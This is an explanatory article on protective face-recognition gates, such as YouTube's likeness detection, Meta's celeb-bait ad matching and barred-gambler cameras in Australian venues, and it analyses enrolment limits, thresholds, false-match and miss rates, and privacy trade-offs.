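# Failure modes of safety measures that depend on an identity-recognition gate

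## Protection that depends on recognising who is there

Some safety measures protect particular people and work only if a computer first recognises them. A video platform that has promised to flag deepfakes of a singer must first detect her face in an upload. A gambling venue that has agreed to turn away a customer who asked to be banned must recognise that customer on arrival. The classifier that performs this recognition is a recognition gate. The system blocks, flags, refuses or alerts staff only after the classifier returns a positive result. Otherwise, it proceeds as though the protected person were absent.

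Many other measures have no identity-recognition gate. Meta runs classifiers over every advertisement to look for breaches of its rules, whoever appears in the picture. *Facing up to Problem Gambling* (Selwyn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of gambling venues in South Australia, points to cashless cards on which players set a loss limit before they enter. The limit applies whether or not a camera recognises the player. These measures can fail too, since a classifier may miss a scam and a player may set the limit too high, but their failures do not depend on whether a person has enrolled or how well a model recognises that person's face.

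### Where gates are in use

YouTube's likeness detection searches new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled, and shows them the videos in which their face seems to be AI-made or altered. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, dates the first pilot to 2025. Since May 2026 the tool has been open to adult creators generally, though not in every country. TikTok was testing its own tool by July 2026, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*.

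Meta uses face matching against "celeb bait", scam ads that use a celebrity's face. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), its systems must first flag an ad as a suspected scam that may show a public figure at risk. They then compare the faces in the ad with that figure's profile pictures, and Meta blocks the ad if the faces match and the ad is indeed a scam.

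South Australia requires gaming rooms of a certain size to have facial recognition cameras that check for barred gamblers, many of whom asked to be barred. Under the rules in Consumer and Business Services' *Facial recognition technology*, the state regulator approves a system only if it can compare people entering the gaming area with a central database of barred people and notify the venue of a suspected match. New South Wales plans to make such cameras compulsory in 2028, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Government to introduce facial recognition at gambling venues*.

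Image generators are an unusual case because the protection may cover a cartoon character or a company's logo as well as a person. The operator makes the generator refuse a request once it recognises the celebrity, character or logo. The recogniser may check the words of the request, the finished picture, or both.

### One video, from enrolment to removal

Suppose a cooking presenter enrols with YouTube, and a month later a scammer uploads a video in which her AI-generated face recommends a diet pill.

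A presenter enrols by sending an identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube uses the selfie video and her own uploads to compute a template, a list of numbers that represents her face, and adds it to the gallery, the set of enrolled people. If verification fails, she can tell because no confirmation email arrives. A presenter who has not enrolled gets no such sign that she is unprotected. The software detects her face along with all the others in a video, finds no matching template, and discards the data. YouTube also misses fakes uploaded before a presenter enrolled, because it searches each video only once, when it is new.

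The scammer's video is now the probe, the new clip that the system searches against the gallery. The next steps follow the order in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face-recognition algorithms. Software must first detect a face in the clip, then align it by turning and scaling it to a standard position. If it detects no face, the later steps have nothing to work on, and the outcome is the same as for a video with nobody in it.

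A neural network then computes a template, which is a list of numbers, from the aligned face. Its developers have trained it to produce similar templates from two pictures of one person and dissimilar templates from pictures of two people. This works reliably only within what Grother calls the capture envelope, the range of pose, light, resolution and occlusion that the model can handle. Outside the envelope the network still produces a template, and unless the operator has added a quality check, nothing marks it as unreliable. A blurred face may yield a template unlike the person's stored template, so the search misses her. Grother also showed that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a picture of somebody else, which could produce a false match.

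Grother also listed the conditions under which a face search will always succeed. One is that nobody has manipulated the image, and a deepfake breaks that condition by definition. A scammer needs the fake to look like the presenter, which helps the gate recognise her, but a face that convinces human viewers won't necessarily produce a template close to hers.

Next the system compares the template from the video with those in the gallery. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score reaches the threshold its owner has chosen. The score is not a probability that the two faces belong to one person, and its scale differs between developers. Grother's example was a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm scored the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches,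 because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on those algorithms. A 2014 NEC algorithm failed to match the photographs, although its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's. About one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high on the NEC algorithm.

If the presenter's score falls just short of the threshold, an automatic gate treats her the same as a complete stranger. Grother contrasts automatic decisions with investigations, in which police or other reviewers set the threshold to zero and look through the most similar faces in the gallery by eye. The faces they review can still include a correct match whose score is too low to pass a gate.

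If the score does reach the threshold, the video appears in a list in the presenter's YouTube account. She can then ask YouTube to remove it, but YouTube may refuse, for instance because it judges the video to be parody. The protection can fail at this stage too, but she can see what happened because she has the video and YouTube's answer. Protection by cameras in venues can also fail after a match. One self-excluded gambler told Selwyn and colleagues that if staff do nothing with a match, the cameras "could be a false sense of security".

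The creator can't tell the earlier failures apart, because each leaves the video off her list. Her list would also be empty if nobody had ever faked her. YouTube tells creators that a short or empty list is normal and "simply indicates that we haven't detected unauthorized use" of their likeness. That is accurate whether there were no fakes or the system missed all of them. Creators who find a missed video themselves have to report it through YouTube's privacy complaint process.

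### Four ways to count the errors

Engineers measure these failures with four rates, two for comparing one image with another and two for searching a whole gallery. The definitions below follow NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The counts are invented and assume a single threshold and a gallery of 10,000 people with one reference image each.

| Rate | What the tester counts | Example |
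|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Pairs of images of two different people that score at or above the threshold | 10 of 10,000,000 pairs, or one in a million |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Pairs of images of one person that score below the threshold | 20 of 1,000 pairs, or 2% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people outside the gallery that still return somebody | 10 of 1,000 searches, or 1% |
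| Miss rate, also called the false negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for enrolled people that fail to return them at or above the threshold | 20 of 1,000 searches, or 2% |

NIST measures the false match rate on pairs of people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. Random pairs would make the algorithm look more accurate, because they would include people who are easy to tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman.

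The table also shows why a search is harder than a single comparison. When somebody outside the gallery walks past a camera, the algorithm has to give a low score to every one of the 10,000 enrolled people, and one high score among them is enough for a false alarm. If the false match rate is the same for everybody, the chance of a false alarm is roughly the size of the gallery multiplied by the false match rate:

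FPIR ≈ N × FMR

NIST derives this relation for galleries in which the false match rate does not vary between groups of people. With 10,000 people and a rate of one in a million it gives 1%, as in the table. With 100,000 people it gives about 10%, although the algorithm is no worse at telling two faces apart. (The relation is an approximation for small values. It cannot hold once the product nears one.)

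The score between an enrolled person and their own reference image does not usually depend on how many other people are in the gallery, so at a fixed threshold the miss rate stays close to the false non-match rate as the gallery grows. False alarms do increase, however, and an owner who wants to keep them at 1% has to raise the threshold, which makes the system miss more of the enrolled people.

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the correct answers. NIST can measure misses because it assembles the probes and knows which of them show people in the gallery. YouTube doesn't have that information for the videos users upload every day, and a pub doesn't have it for the people who come through its door. They can count and check their matches, but to count their misses they would need another way to find the enrolled people whom the gate failed to recognise.

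### What an error costs, and who notices it

A missed match can be trivial or serious, depending on what the system is for. In one of NIST's examples, a door opens for enrolled staff, and an employee whom the camera fails to match has to try again or find another way in. The employee notices the error at once and has every reason to complain. NIST's other examples are a person who applies for a visa under a second name after an earlier refusal, and a suspect whose crime-scene photograph cannot be matched. In both, the missed match helps that person and harms the visa office or the public.

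A protective gate differs from all of these because the person it fails to recognise is the one it was meant to help. The cooking presenter cannot try again, because she is not standing in front of a camera. She may never see the video, and meanwhile it is online and her viewers are buying the pills. The scammer has no reason to report the error, and the platform has recorded an ordinary upload.

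The gambler's case is less clear-cut, because a self-excluded gambler who gets past the camera has got what they wanted that evening. Staff told Selwyn and colleagues that a few customers pull their hats down or wear sunglasses as they come in. But the gambler asked for the ban, and the money they lose is their own. They are also in a poor position to complain, because complaining would mean admitting that they broke the ban.

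South Australian gaming venues record false matches but not misses. When the system signals a possible match, staff must file a report that either confirms it or marks it as false, but they file nothing when the system fails to recognise a barred gambler. Selwyn and colleagues could therefore collect plenty of evidence on false matches. Staff in small venues got a few matches a week, which were often wrong, and some regulars set off the alert on every visit, until they and the staff came to expect it. The researchers could only presume that misses also happened regularly. Their evidence comes from interviews and visits to six venues, so it can't be used to estimate either rate.

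Misses sometimes come to light when a better detector replaces a worse one. A supplier told the same researchers about a venue that believed it was catching four or five self-excluded gamblers a month, then counted 30 to 40 after the cameras were installed. If the figure is right, staff had been missing most of them for years. But the figure comes from a company that sells cameras, and some of the 30 to 40 may have been false matches. It also doesn't show how many gamblers the cameras miss.

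Human reviewers can reject false matches but cannot recover misses, because they see only what the gate passes on. On YouTube the enrolled person is the first reviewer. If the software confuses the presenter with another woman, she sees a video of a stranger in her list and can ignore it, losing only a minute. YouTube also warns creators that clips from their genuine videos may appear. In those cases the software has recognised the right person, but the footage is not fake. A system of this sort has to get both judgements right.

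False matches do more harm when they trigger action before anybody has checked them, or when the check is careless. The harm then falls on somebody who was never part of the arrangement. Since August 2026, a likeness claim on YouTube can block a video from view entirely. An uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds, one of which is that the person named does not appear in the video. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) identifies this ground as the one most likely to arise from a false match. Lawful content can disappear this way, but the uploader gets an email about the claim and can contest it through a form.

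People whom a camera wrongly flags in a shop or pub notice immediately. Some staff in South Australia, short of time and worried that their venue could be fined up to $10,000, had begun giving customers five seconds to leave as soon as an alert appeared. In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that Rite Aid staff confronted customers over bad matches, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid's gate protected the shop's stock, not the people enrolled in the system, but a gambling venue that stops the wrong customer makes the same mistake. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later found thousands of false matches in Rite Aid's system, but no comparable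 count exists of the shoplifters it failed to recognise.

False alarms are more visible than missed recognitions, which probably affects how owners tune their systems. NIST notes that they usually choose a threshold to hit a target for false alarms, sometimes simply to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers. This is sensible when false alarms bring complaints and extra work. People the system fails to recognise because of that threshold do not complain, since most of them do not know it happened.

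## Who is enrolled: three kinds of deployed system

A recognition gate can find only people whose faces are in its gallery, so it cannot protect people who are not enrolled. Each operator decides who may enrol, what proof they must give, and whether people are enrolled by default. YouTube, Meta and the Australian states that allow cameras in gambling venues have made these choices quite differently.

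| | YouTube likeness detection | Meta's scam-ad matching | Gambling cameras in South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Adults, in countries where the tool is available | Public figures whom Meta invites or adds | Gamblers who ask for a ban, or whom a third party has had barred |
| Reference images | A selfie video and the person's own uploads | The person's Facebook and Instagram photos | A photograph in the state's barring database |
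| What the system searches | Each new upload, once | Ads that already look like scams | Faces of people entering the gaming area |
| What follows a match | The person reviews the video and may ask for its removal | Meta checks for a scam and removes the ad | Staff check the match and turn the person away |

### YouTube: any adult, but only on request

YouTube opened its tool in stages, starting with famous creators. Rijo dates YouTube's joint announcement with the Hollywood talent agency CAA to December 2024, and the first named testers, including MrBeast, to April 2025. In October 2025 YouTube admitted members of its Partner Program, through which it shares advertising income with established channels. A pilot for officials, political candidates and journalists followed in March 2026. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), the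 company would not say who was in the pilot, even when asked about President Trump.

In April, celebrities became eligible even without a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). The largest expansion came in May, when YouTube began admitting all creators over 18. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reports that YouTube counts virtually any eligible user as a creator, so an adult with no audience can enrol.

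YouTube searches only new uploads, so the fakes it can find also depend on these dates. If the cooking presenter runs a small channel outside the Partner Program, she could not have enrolled before May 2026, and the search will never cover a fake of her uploaded in April 2026.

YouTube's help page lists the remaining conditions. The tool is still experimental. Only a channel's owner or manager can set it up, and everyone who appears on camera has to enrol separately. Verification takes up to five days and can fail, for example, when a team shares one Google account. YouTube ties the account to whichever member first verified their identity for payments, so a colleague's ID won't match the name. It advises each member to join the channel as a manager from their own account. A show with two hosts might easily end up with only one of them enrolled.

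Enrolment can also lapse. YouTube keeps a template for at most three years after the person last signed in, so a presenter who stops signing in will eventually drop out of the gallery, though scammers may still use her face.

Until late 2026 the search covered only faces, so it could not have matched a video that laid the presenter's cloned voice over pictures of food. At an event in September, YouTube said it would add speaking voices later in the year and let people enrol by phone (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the voice check as an extra layer meant to improve match accuracy. This could mean that a matching face or a matching voice is enough to list a video, in which case the tool will miss fewer fakes. It could also mean that the tool needs both, in which case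 it will list fewer innocent videos but miss more fakes, including any that pair the presenter's face with an actor's voice.

Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December that YouTube was starting to offer musicians and their representatives a separate tool for singing voices. Like the face search, it covers only artists who opt in.

When YouTube admitted celebrities in April, it said that removals so far had been "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. A number would have been more useful. The phrase could mean that there are few fakes, that the software misses most of them, that creators leave the ones they see online, or that YouTube refuses their requests, and each explanation calls for a different response. A lack of fakes probably isn't the full explanation, since PPC Land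 documented scam videos in January 2026 that used a financial creator's face and that YouTube was slow to take down. However, one case doesn't give a rate, and YouTube made its statement about removals before it opened the system to adults in general.

TikTok has also begun with prominent people. Its tool is for politicians and government officials, who prove their identity through a certified outside service (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*).

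### Meta: public figures, and only in suspicious ads

In October 2024, after testing its system on a small group of celebrities, Meta began notifying a larger group that it was enrolling them and that they could opt out. In the UK and the European Union, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024, updated several times since), public figures have instead received notifications since March 2025 that invite them to opt in. An actor in Paris who ignores the notification is therefore unprotected, whereas one in a launch country would be enrolled. People often leave default settings alone, so the opt-in rule probably means that far fewer public figures are enrolled in Europe.

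The gallery held nearly 500,000 public figures by September 2025. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that Meta put the number at "more than 500,000" in February 2026. These public figures are a very small share of the people whose pictures a scammer could copy from Facebook.

Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company computes templates, which it calls embeddings, from a person's current and earlier profile photos and from other photos they have uploaded to their profile. People don't have to send Meta a selfie to enrol, but the quality of the reference images depends on what they have posted. Meta suggests having at least one photo that shows nobody else, presumably because software can't tell whose face is whose in a group picture. If someone has only posted pictures of a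 logo or their dog, Meta may have little to compare an ad against. When a person deletes a photo, Meta deletes the template it made from it, so a politician who removes her old profile pictures also reduces her own protection. Meta recomputes each template every 12 months, but it uses the same photo, so the new template doesn't reflect changes in the person's face.

Meta compares faces only in ads that its other software has already flagged as suspicious, because celebrities appear in plenty of honest ads and a face match alone doesn't show that an ad is a scam. This can fail an enrolled person, since Meta never compares faces in a scam ad that looks harmless, however clear the picture. Scammers make their ads look harmless by cloaking, which means showing a platform's reviewers an innocent page and everybody else the scam. Engadget reports that cloaking has at times hindered Meta's review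 systems, and that Meta says it has since become better at detecting it.

The scam classifiers do not depend on enrolment, so they also give some protection to people outside the gallery. For example, Meta may still block a fraudulent ad that uses an unenrolled doctor's face, but it will not have a face match as extra evidence when the classifiers' results suggest a scam but are inconclusive.

The first of Meta's two published results is that user reports of celeb-bait ads, as a share of all ad impressions, fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. Social Media Today describes this as a fall since Meta deployed the matching, which suggests that face recognition caused it. Meta names face recognition as one of several measures it had introduced since the year before, and the matching began in the UK and the EU only partway through the six months. User reports are also an imperfect measure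 of scams, because they can fall when there are fewer scams, when fakes become good enough that users no longer notice them, or when users give up on reporting.

The second result is more informative. In testing, expanding face recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait ads that Meta could detect and remove. If the tests compared the two methods on the same ads, the older method must have found fewer than half of them, because otherwise the number could not have doubled. Meta gave the ratio without the total, so the miss rate can't be calculated. Out of 1,000 scam ads, for example, detections could have more than doubled from 50 to 110, leaving 890 ads online, or from 450 to 910, leaving 90.

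Outside evidence suggests that many celeb-bait ads remained. Engadget has documented ads on Facebook that used Elon Musk and Fox News presenters to sell fake diabetes cures. It notes that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has criticised the company for doing too little about such scams. It also cites a Reuters report that Meta's researchers once estimated that up to 10% of its advertising revenue could come from scams and banned products. That estimate covers every kind of scam, so it can't be used to count celebrity fakes, but it is a reason not to rely only on Meta's account of its progress.

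### Gambling venues: people who ask for a ban

The gallery in South Australia consists mostly of people who want to be stopped from gambling. The regulator recorded 4,553 barrings in the financial year 2024–25, including some that third parties requested, according to Consumer and Business Services' *2024-25 information*. Of these, 253 came through a QR code that gamblers can scan to take a break. Selwyn and colleagues note that only a small proportion of problem gamblers join self-exclusion schemes, so most of the people whom the cameras might help are not in the database.

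The law requires cameras only in venues that are authorised to run 30 or more gaming machines and have at least one that takes banknotes. Staff told Selwyn and colleagues they suspected that self-excluded gamblers were moving to smaller pubs without cameras. Nobody has counted how many do. Some smaller venues have installed cameras voluntarily, and by February 2024 a total of 256 venues had them, including the Adelaide Casino.

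That total comes from a minister's written answer in the Parliament of South Australia's *Adelaide Casino* (2024), which also gives one of the few public counts of what such a system does. Together with two earlier official figures that Selwyn and colleagues collected, it gives a rough history:

| Point in the scheme | Face scans so far | Possible matches so far | Scans per possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
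| After about six months | 50 million | 1,700 | about 29,000 |
| About a year later | 367 million | 9,000 | about 41,000 |
| February 2024 | 817 million | 33,000 | about 25,000 |

Between the last two counts the cameras made about 450 million scans and raised about 24,000 alerts, or one alert per 19,000 scans, which is more than double the earlier rate. The cameras may have become better at finding barred gamblers, but more people in the database, lower thresholds at venues or more false matches could also explain the rise. The scan count includes repeat visits, so a regular who comes every Friday adds at least one scan each week. These figures measure the system's activity and can't show what share of barred gamblers it misses.

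The minister listed causes of inaccuracy in the system, including poor reference photographs, dim rooms, badly angled cameras and disguise. He said that venues should use the technology to supplement staff rather than replace them.

Better evidence about misses comes from Melbourne, where the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC) regulates the city's casino, Crown. A decision by the regulator (VGCCC, 2024) identified 427 self-excluded people who had entered the casino on 750 occasions. Of these, 242 had gambled, on 451 occasions. Crown accepted that the 427 had got in. Each entry was a failure of protection, but not necessarily of a camera, since staff can also overlook an alert or act on it too late. The count must be too low, because it relies on reports of people whom somebody eventually noticed. The regulator fined Crown A$2 million. Its chair, Fran Thorn, said in *Crown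 fined $2 million for self-exclusion breaches* that a number of these patrons were going to "considerable lengths" to avoid detection.

In a later case, an excluded person entered Crown, hid their identity and gambled for nearly 15 hours. The casino's surveillance systems did not identify the person, and staff learned of the breach only when a VGCCC inspector told them, according to a statement by the regulator quoted in Focus Gaming News. Without the inspector, the casino's records would not have shown the breach. Crown responded by rearranging the entrances to the gaming floor and reviewing the placement of its face-recognition cameras, according to VGCCC. VGCCC (2025) also lists a photo kiosk and signs with built-in face recognition among the controls that Crown had added.

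The supplier of the Adelaide Casino's system had also installed it in more than 150 gambling locations in New Zealand by early 2024, according to the South Australian minister. He did not say how many excluded gamblers the cameras had found or missed.

In New South Wales, gamblers exclude themselves through separate agreements with particular venues, so a person excluded from one club may be unknown to the club across the road. iTnews' *NSW mandates facial recognition in gaming reform package* reports that the state plans a single register for every hotel and club with gaming machines by 2028. Joining the register once should then put a gambler in every venue's gallery, which better cameras could not do.

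### People outside the gallery

Teenagers are the clearest case of exclusion by rule. A 16-year-old with a popular YouTube channel cannot enrol. If somebody makes a fake video of her, a parent or guardian can file a privacy complaint, as Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* explains. But the family has to find the video themselves, whereas the tool searches for such videos for enrolled adults.

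An adult without a government photo ID cannot complete YouTube's verification, and neither can one who has an ID but lives in a country where the tool is unavailable. They can also use the complaint form, but they too must first find the fake.

Meta excludes people who are not prominent enough. If a scammer takes a pharmacist's photograph from her shop's website and uses it in a fake endorsement, she has as much to lose as a television presenter, perhaps more, since fewer people will realise that the endorsement is false. But she is unlikely to count as a public figure at risk. Image generators also protect famous people better, because a model can recognise them from its training data. YouTube's rules since May are much better in this respect, although the pharmacist would have to know that the tool exists and expect to need it.

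Other people could enrol but refuse. YouTube requires enrollees to consent to biometric searching, and Meta tells public figures that it can't actively look for misuse of their image in this way without face recognition, though a person sometimes reviews images by hand. Social Media Today reports that Facebook shut down its earlier face-recognition feature in 2021 after a backlash over automatic photo tagging, and that Meta paid billions in settlements over biometric privacy. Somebody who remembers this may reasonably decide that Meta should not have a template of their face, even to protect them. But Meta offers no face search that works without a template, so they must choose between the risk of giving Meta their biometric data and the risk that misuse of their image goes undetected.

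### The privacy case for a small gallery

Privacy advocates have good reasons for wanting such galleries kept small. A person can change a stolen password but not their face. Searching for one person also means scanning everyone else who appears. YouTube scans the faces of bystanders and children but relies on consent only for people who enrolled. For the rest it claims a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. In South Australia, the cameras scanned more than 24,000 faces for each possible match, nearly all of them belonging to people who had not asked to be scanned.

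Operators also tend to find new uses for a system once they have it. The gambling industry said the cameras would serve only the self-exclusion scheme, while campaigners warned of mission creep, according to Context's *Australia bets on facial recognition for problem gamblers*. Officials and suppliers in South Australia were already talking to Selwyn and colleagues about using the cameras to enforce liquor licences and to detect whether customers were having a good time. iTnews cites 2022 reports that three clubs in New South Wales had used face recognition partly to identify high-spending customers, which is close to the opposite of protection for a venue that profits from gambling.

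YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* justifies the identity check separately, as a guard against abuse. The tool sometimes lists genuine footage as well as fakes, so if anyone could enrol any face, a stalker could upload a picture of a former partner and receive a list of new videos that might show her. Requiring an ID and a live selfie makes that much harder, and I don't expect any operator to drop this requirement just to admit people without documents.

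The reply to the privacy case is that keeping the gallery small does not reduce scanning. YouTube's software has to detect every face in a new upload whether ten people have enrolled or ten million, and a camera at a pub door scans every customer even if the database holds a single name. Admitting another volunteer adds one stored template and exposes no further bystanders. Most of the privacy loss therefore comes from running the gate at all. Once the gate is running, turning away people who want to join protects little privacy and leaves them without the gate's protection.

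Rules about use can deal with mission creep more directly than a limit on the number of people enrolled. New South Wales's March 2026 code bars venues from using face-recognition data for marketing, even if the customer agrees, and from linking it to sign-in records or payment systems. YouTube deletes a person's template when they turn the tool off, and asks separately before using it to improve its detection models. Such promises depend on enforcement, however, and the New South Wales code is not enforceable.

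A larger gallery is a more attractive target for thieves and produces more false alarms at a fixed threshold. These are reasons to admit people carefully, but not to select them by fame. The case for excluding children is stronger, because a parent would be consenting for them to let a company hold their biometric data. Even so, a platform could let a guardian enrol a teenager who has already been the target of a fake, and keep the template only as long as the family wanted.

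### Privacy rules and the counting of misses

The same privacy rules make misses harder to count. YouTube discards its data on faces that match nobody in the gallery. Meta deletes the facial data it takes from an ad whether or not there is a match. Under the New South Wales code, venues are to discard both the template and the image of any customer who does not match an excluded person. The system treats a self-excluded gambler it fails to recognise as one of those customers, so the venue also discards the data that could reveal the miss.

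The loss is more serious for some systems than for others. YouTube still has the video and could search it again with better software, but a venue that has discarded the picture cannot repeat the search unless its ordinary security cameras also recorded the customer.

Operators could measure misses without keeping strangers' faces, for instance by sending in volunteers whose photographs are in the database and counting how many the cameras flag. South Australia may already have similar data. According to the minister's answer, its inspectors regularly check that cameras are well placed and that "detections are occurring", but he also said that the Gambling Administration Act prevents the government from disclosing detailed findings. The regulator does publish overall inspection results. In 2024–25, about 76% of 4,744 inspections found the operator compliant and 21% did not. Those inspections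 covered everything from staff training to loyalty programmes, so a venue could pass with a camera that misses most of the people it is meant to detect.

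## Match thresholds, gallery size and false alarms

The share of enrolled people whom a gate misses depends partly on the match threshold, which its operator sets. Lighting, disguise and old reference photographs also matter, but an operator can change the threshold in minutes, and usually does so with false alarms in mind.

### One threshold sets both errors

Suppose a camera at a pub door compares customers with photographs of barred gamblers. Barred gamblers mostly get high match scores and other customers mostly get low ones, but the two ranges overlap. A barred gambler who walks in with his head down scores 0.38. A woman who has never gambled, but looks a little like somebody on the list, scores 0.41. A threshold of 0.35 flags both and a threshold of 0.45 flags neither, and no threshold flags the gambler without also flagging the woman.

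Engineers plot this trade-off as an error trade-off curve, with the false positive identification rate (FPIR) on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve represents one threshold, and stricter thresholds lie further left, where false alarms are rarer and misses more common. Testers usually space the horizontal axis so that each step to the left divides the false alarm rate by ten, because operators care about the difference between one false alarm in 1,000 searches and one in 10,000. An operator can pick a tolerable false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and read the corresponding miss rate off the curve.

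A better algorithm has a lower curve, but two algorithms' curves can cross, so the one that misses fewer people at one setting may miss more at another. NIST notes in its fingerprint tests that a single figure, such as a hit rate, cannot fully represent accuracy, and the same is true of face recognition.

Operators who set the match threshold to meet a false-alarm target get whatever miss rate that threshold produces. They may have based the target on how many alerts three employees can check in a day, not on how many enrolled people the system should find. They can set the threshold this way without knowing the miss rate.

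Some operators start without measuring either error. According to NIST, they often adopt their supplier's recommended threshold, which the supplier may have calibrated on a different mix of people. NIST suggests running a large batch of searches offline through the installed system and setting the threshold from the results.

### What happens as the gallery grows

Multiplying the gallery size, N, by the false match rate (FMR) gives the FPIR only while the product is small, so large galleries need the exact formula. A single comparison between two different people stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Any other outcome is a false alarm, so:

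FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate of one in a million, the FPIR is still about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 people. For 500,000 people, roughly the number of public figures in Meta's gallery, it is 39%. Multiplying the rate by the gallery size would give 50%, because that counts a search with two false matches twice. One in a million is strict by most measures. Grother notes that Apple claims about that rate for Face ID, which compares a face with one phone owner's. A threshold good enough for a phone would therefore return a wrong person in about two of every five searches of a gallery the size of Meta's. At a false match rate of one in a hundred million, the FPIR for that gallery falls to about 0.5%.

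An operator can get to that lower rate by raising the threshold. The invented figures below show what this does to misses.

| Threshold | False match rate | FPIR with 10,000 enrolled | FPIR with 100,000 enrolled | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 15% |

An operator with 10,000 people enrolled and a target false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% sets the threshold at 0.35 and misses enrolled people 2% of the time. If another 90,000 people enrol, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.40 to keep the FPIR at 1%, and the miss rate rises to 5%. If each of the original 10,000 people appeared once, the system would now miss 500 of them instead of 200, even though their faces and reference photographs haven't changed.

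NIST gives the example of a casino that searches 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is one in 2,000, so staff get about five false alarms a day. NIST suggests that they check each one by taking more photographs, comparing faces by eye, and looking at the visitor's car and companions. With 5,000 people on the list, there would be about 50 false alarms a day, and a casino that had to check them all this way would probably raise the threshold. New South Wales may have the same problem when its single register puts every excluded gambler in the state into each venue's gallery.

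Where enrolled people check their own matches, as on YouTube, there is less pressure than in a casino to tighten the threshold as more people enrol. The number of strangers in the cooking presenter's list depends on how many faces YouTube searches and on the false match rate, not on how many other people are enrolled. If YouTube searched ten million faces a day at a false match rate of one in a million, she would find about ten strangers a day in her list, whether the gallery held a thousand people or a million. A growing number of uploads would still add strangers to her list.

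The formula also doesn't fit every algorithm. NIST warns that some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, while others index the templates so that a search can find similar faces without comparing every template. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* repeats the warning and says that testers have to measure how such algorithms treat different groups in actual searches. Adjusting scores according to the gallery spares the operator from raising the threshold, but whatever lowers a stranger's score could also lower an enrolled person's score.

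With good photographs, a larger gallery seems to raise miss rates only modestly. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) compared galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people while holding the FPIR at 1%. Miss rates rose slowly with gallery size, and much less than they did when the reference photographs were up to 18 years old. A larger gallery should raise miss rates more where many enrolled people already score close to the threshold, as they would on blurred video.

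### When almost nobody in front of the gate is enrolled

Suppose a platform searches the faces in a million ads. A hundred of them are scams that use an enrolled person's face, and the other 999,900 show nobody in the gallery. With a miss rate of 20% and an FPIR of 1%, the system finds 80 of the 100 scams and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is right, although the software gives the correct answer in about 99% of searches. At a minute per alert, checking them all takes an employee about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work.

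The false alarms outnumber the true alerts because so few of the people searched are enrolled, and a better algorithm helps only if its FPIR is very low. The platform could raise the threshold to bring the FPIR down to 0.01%, which would leave 100 false alarms, but it would also lose some of the 80 true alerts. The number lost depends on the algorithm's tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

The platform could instead run the face search only on ads that already look suspicious, as Meta does. Suppose this suspicion test flags 80 of the 100 scams and 1% of the other ads. The face search then finds 64 of the 80 scams and raises about 100 false alarms. An employee can check these 164 alerts in under three hours, and about two in five are correct.

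If the two tests fail independently, the suspicion test misses 16 scams that the face search would have caught, so the whole system misses 36 of the 100 instead of 20. The total would stay at 20 if the suspicion test missed only ads that the face search would have missed anyway, and it would be 40 if the two never failed on the same ad. If the tests do fail independently, a higher threshold is the better choice only if it can bring the FPIR down to 0.01% with fewer than 36 misses. The extra misses are easy to overlook because the scams that look harmless never reach the face search, so a test of the face search alone would still give a miss rate of 20%.

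### Miss rates in NIST's tests

The leading algorithms miss far fewer than 20% of people in good photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that an Idemia algorithm was correct 99.88% of the time, a miss rate of 0.12%, in NIST's February 2023 test, which searched a gallery of police mugshots of 12 million people. The test sets the threshold to allow three false alarms per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, published a year later.

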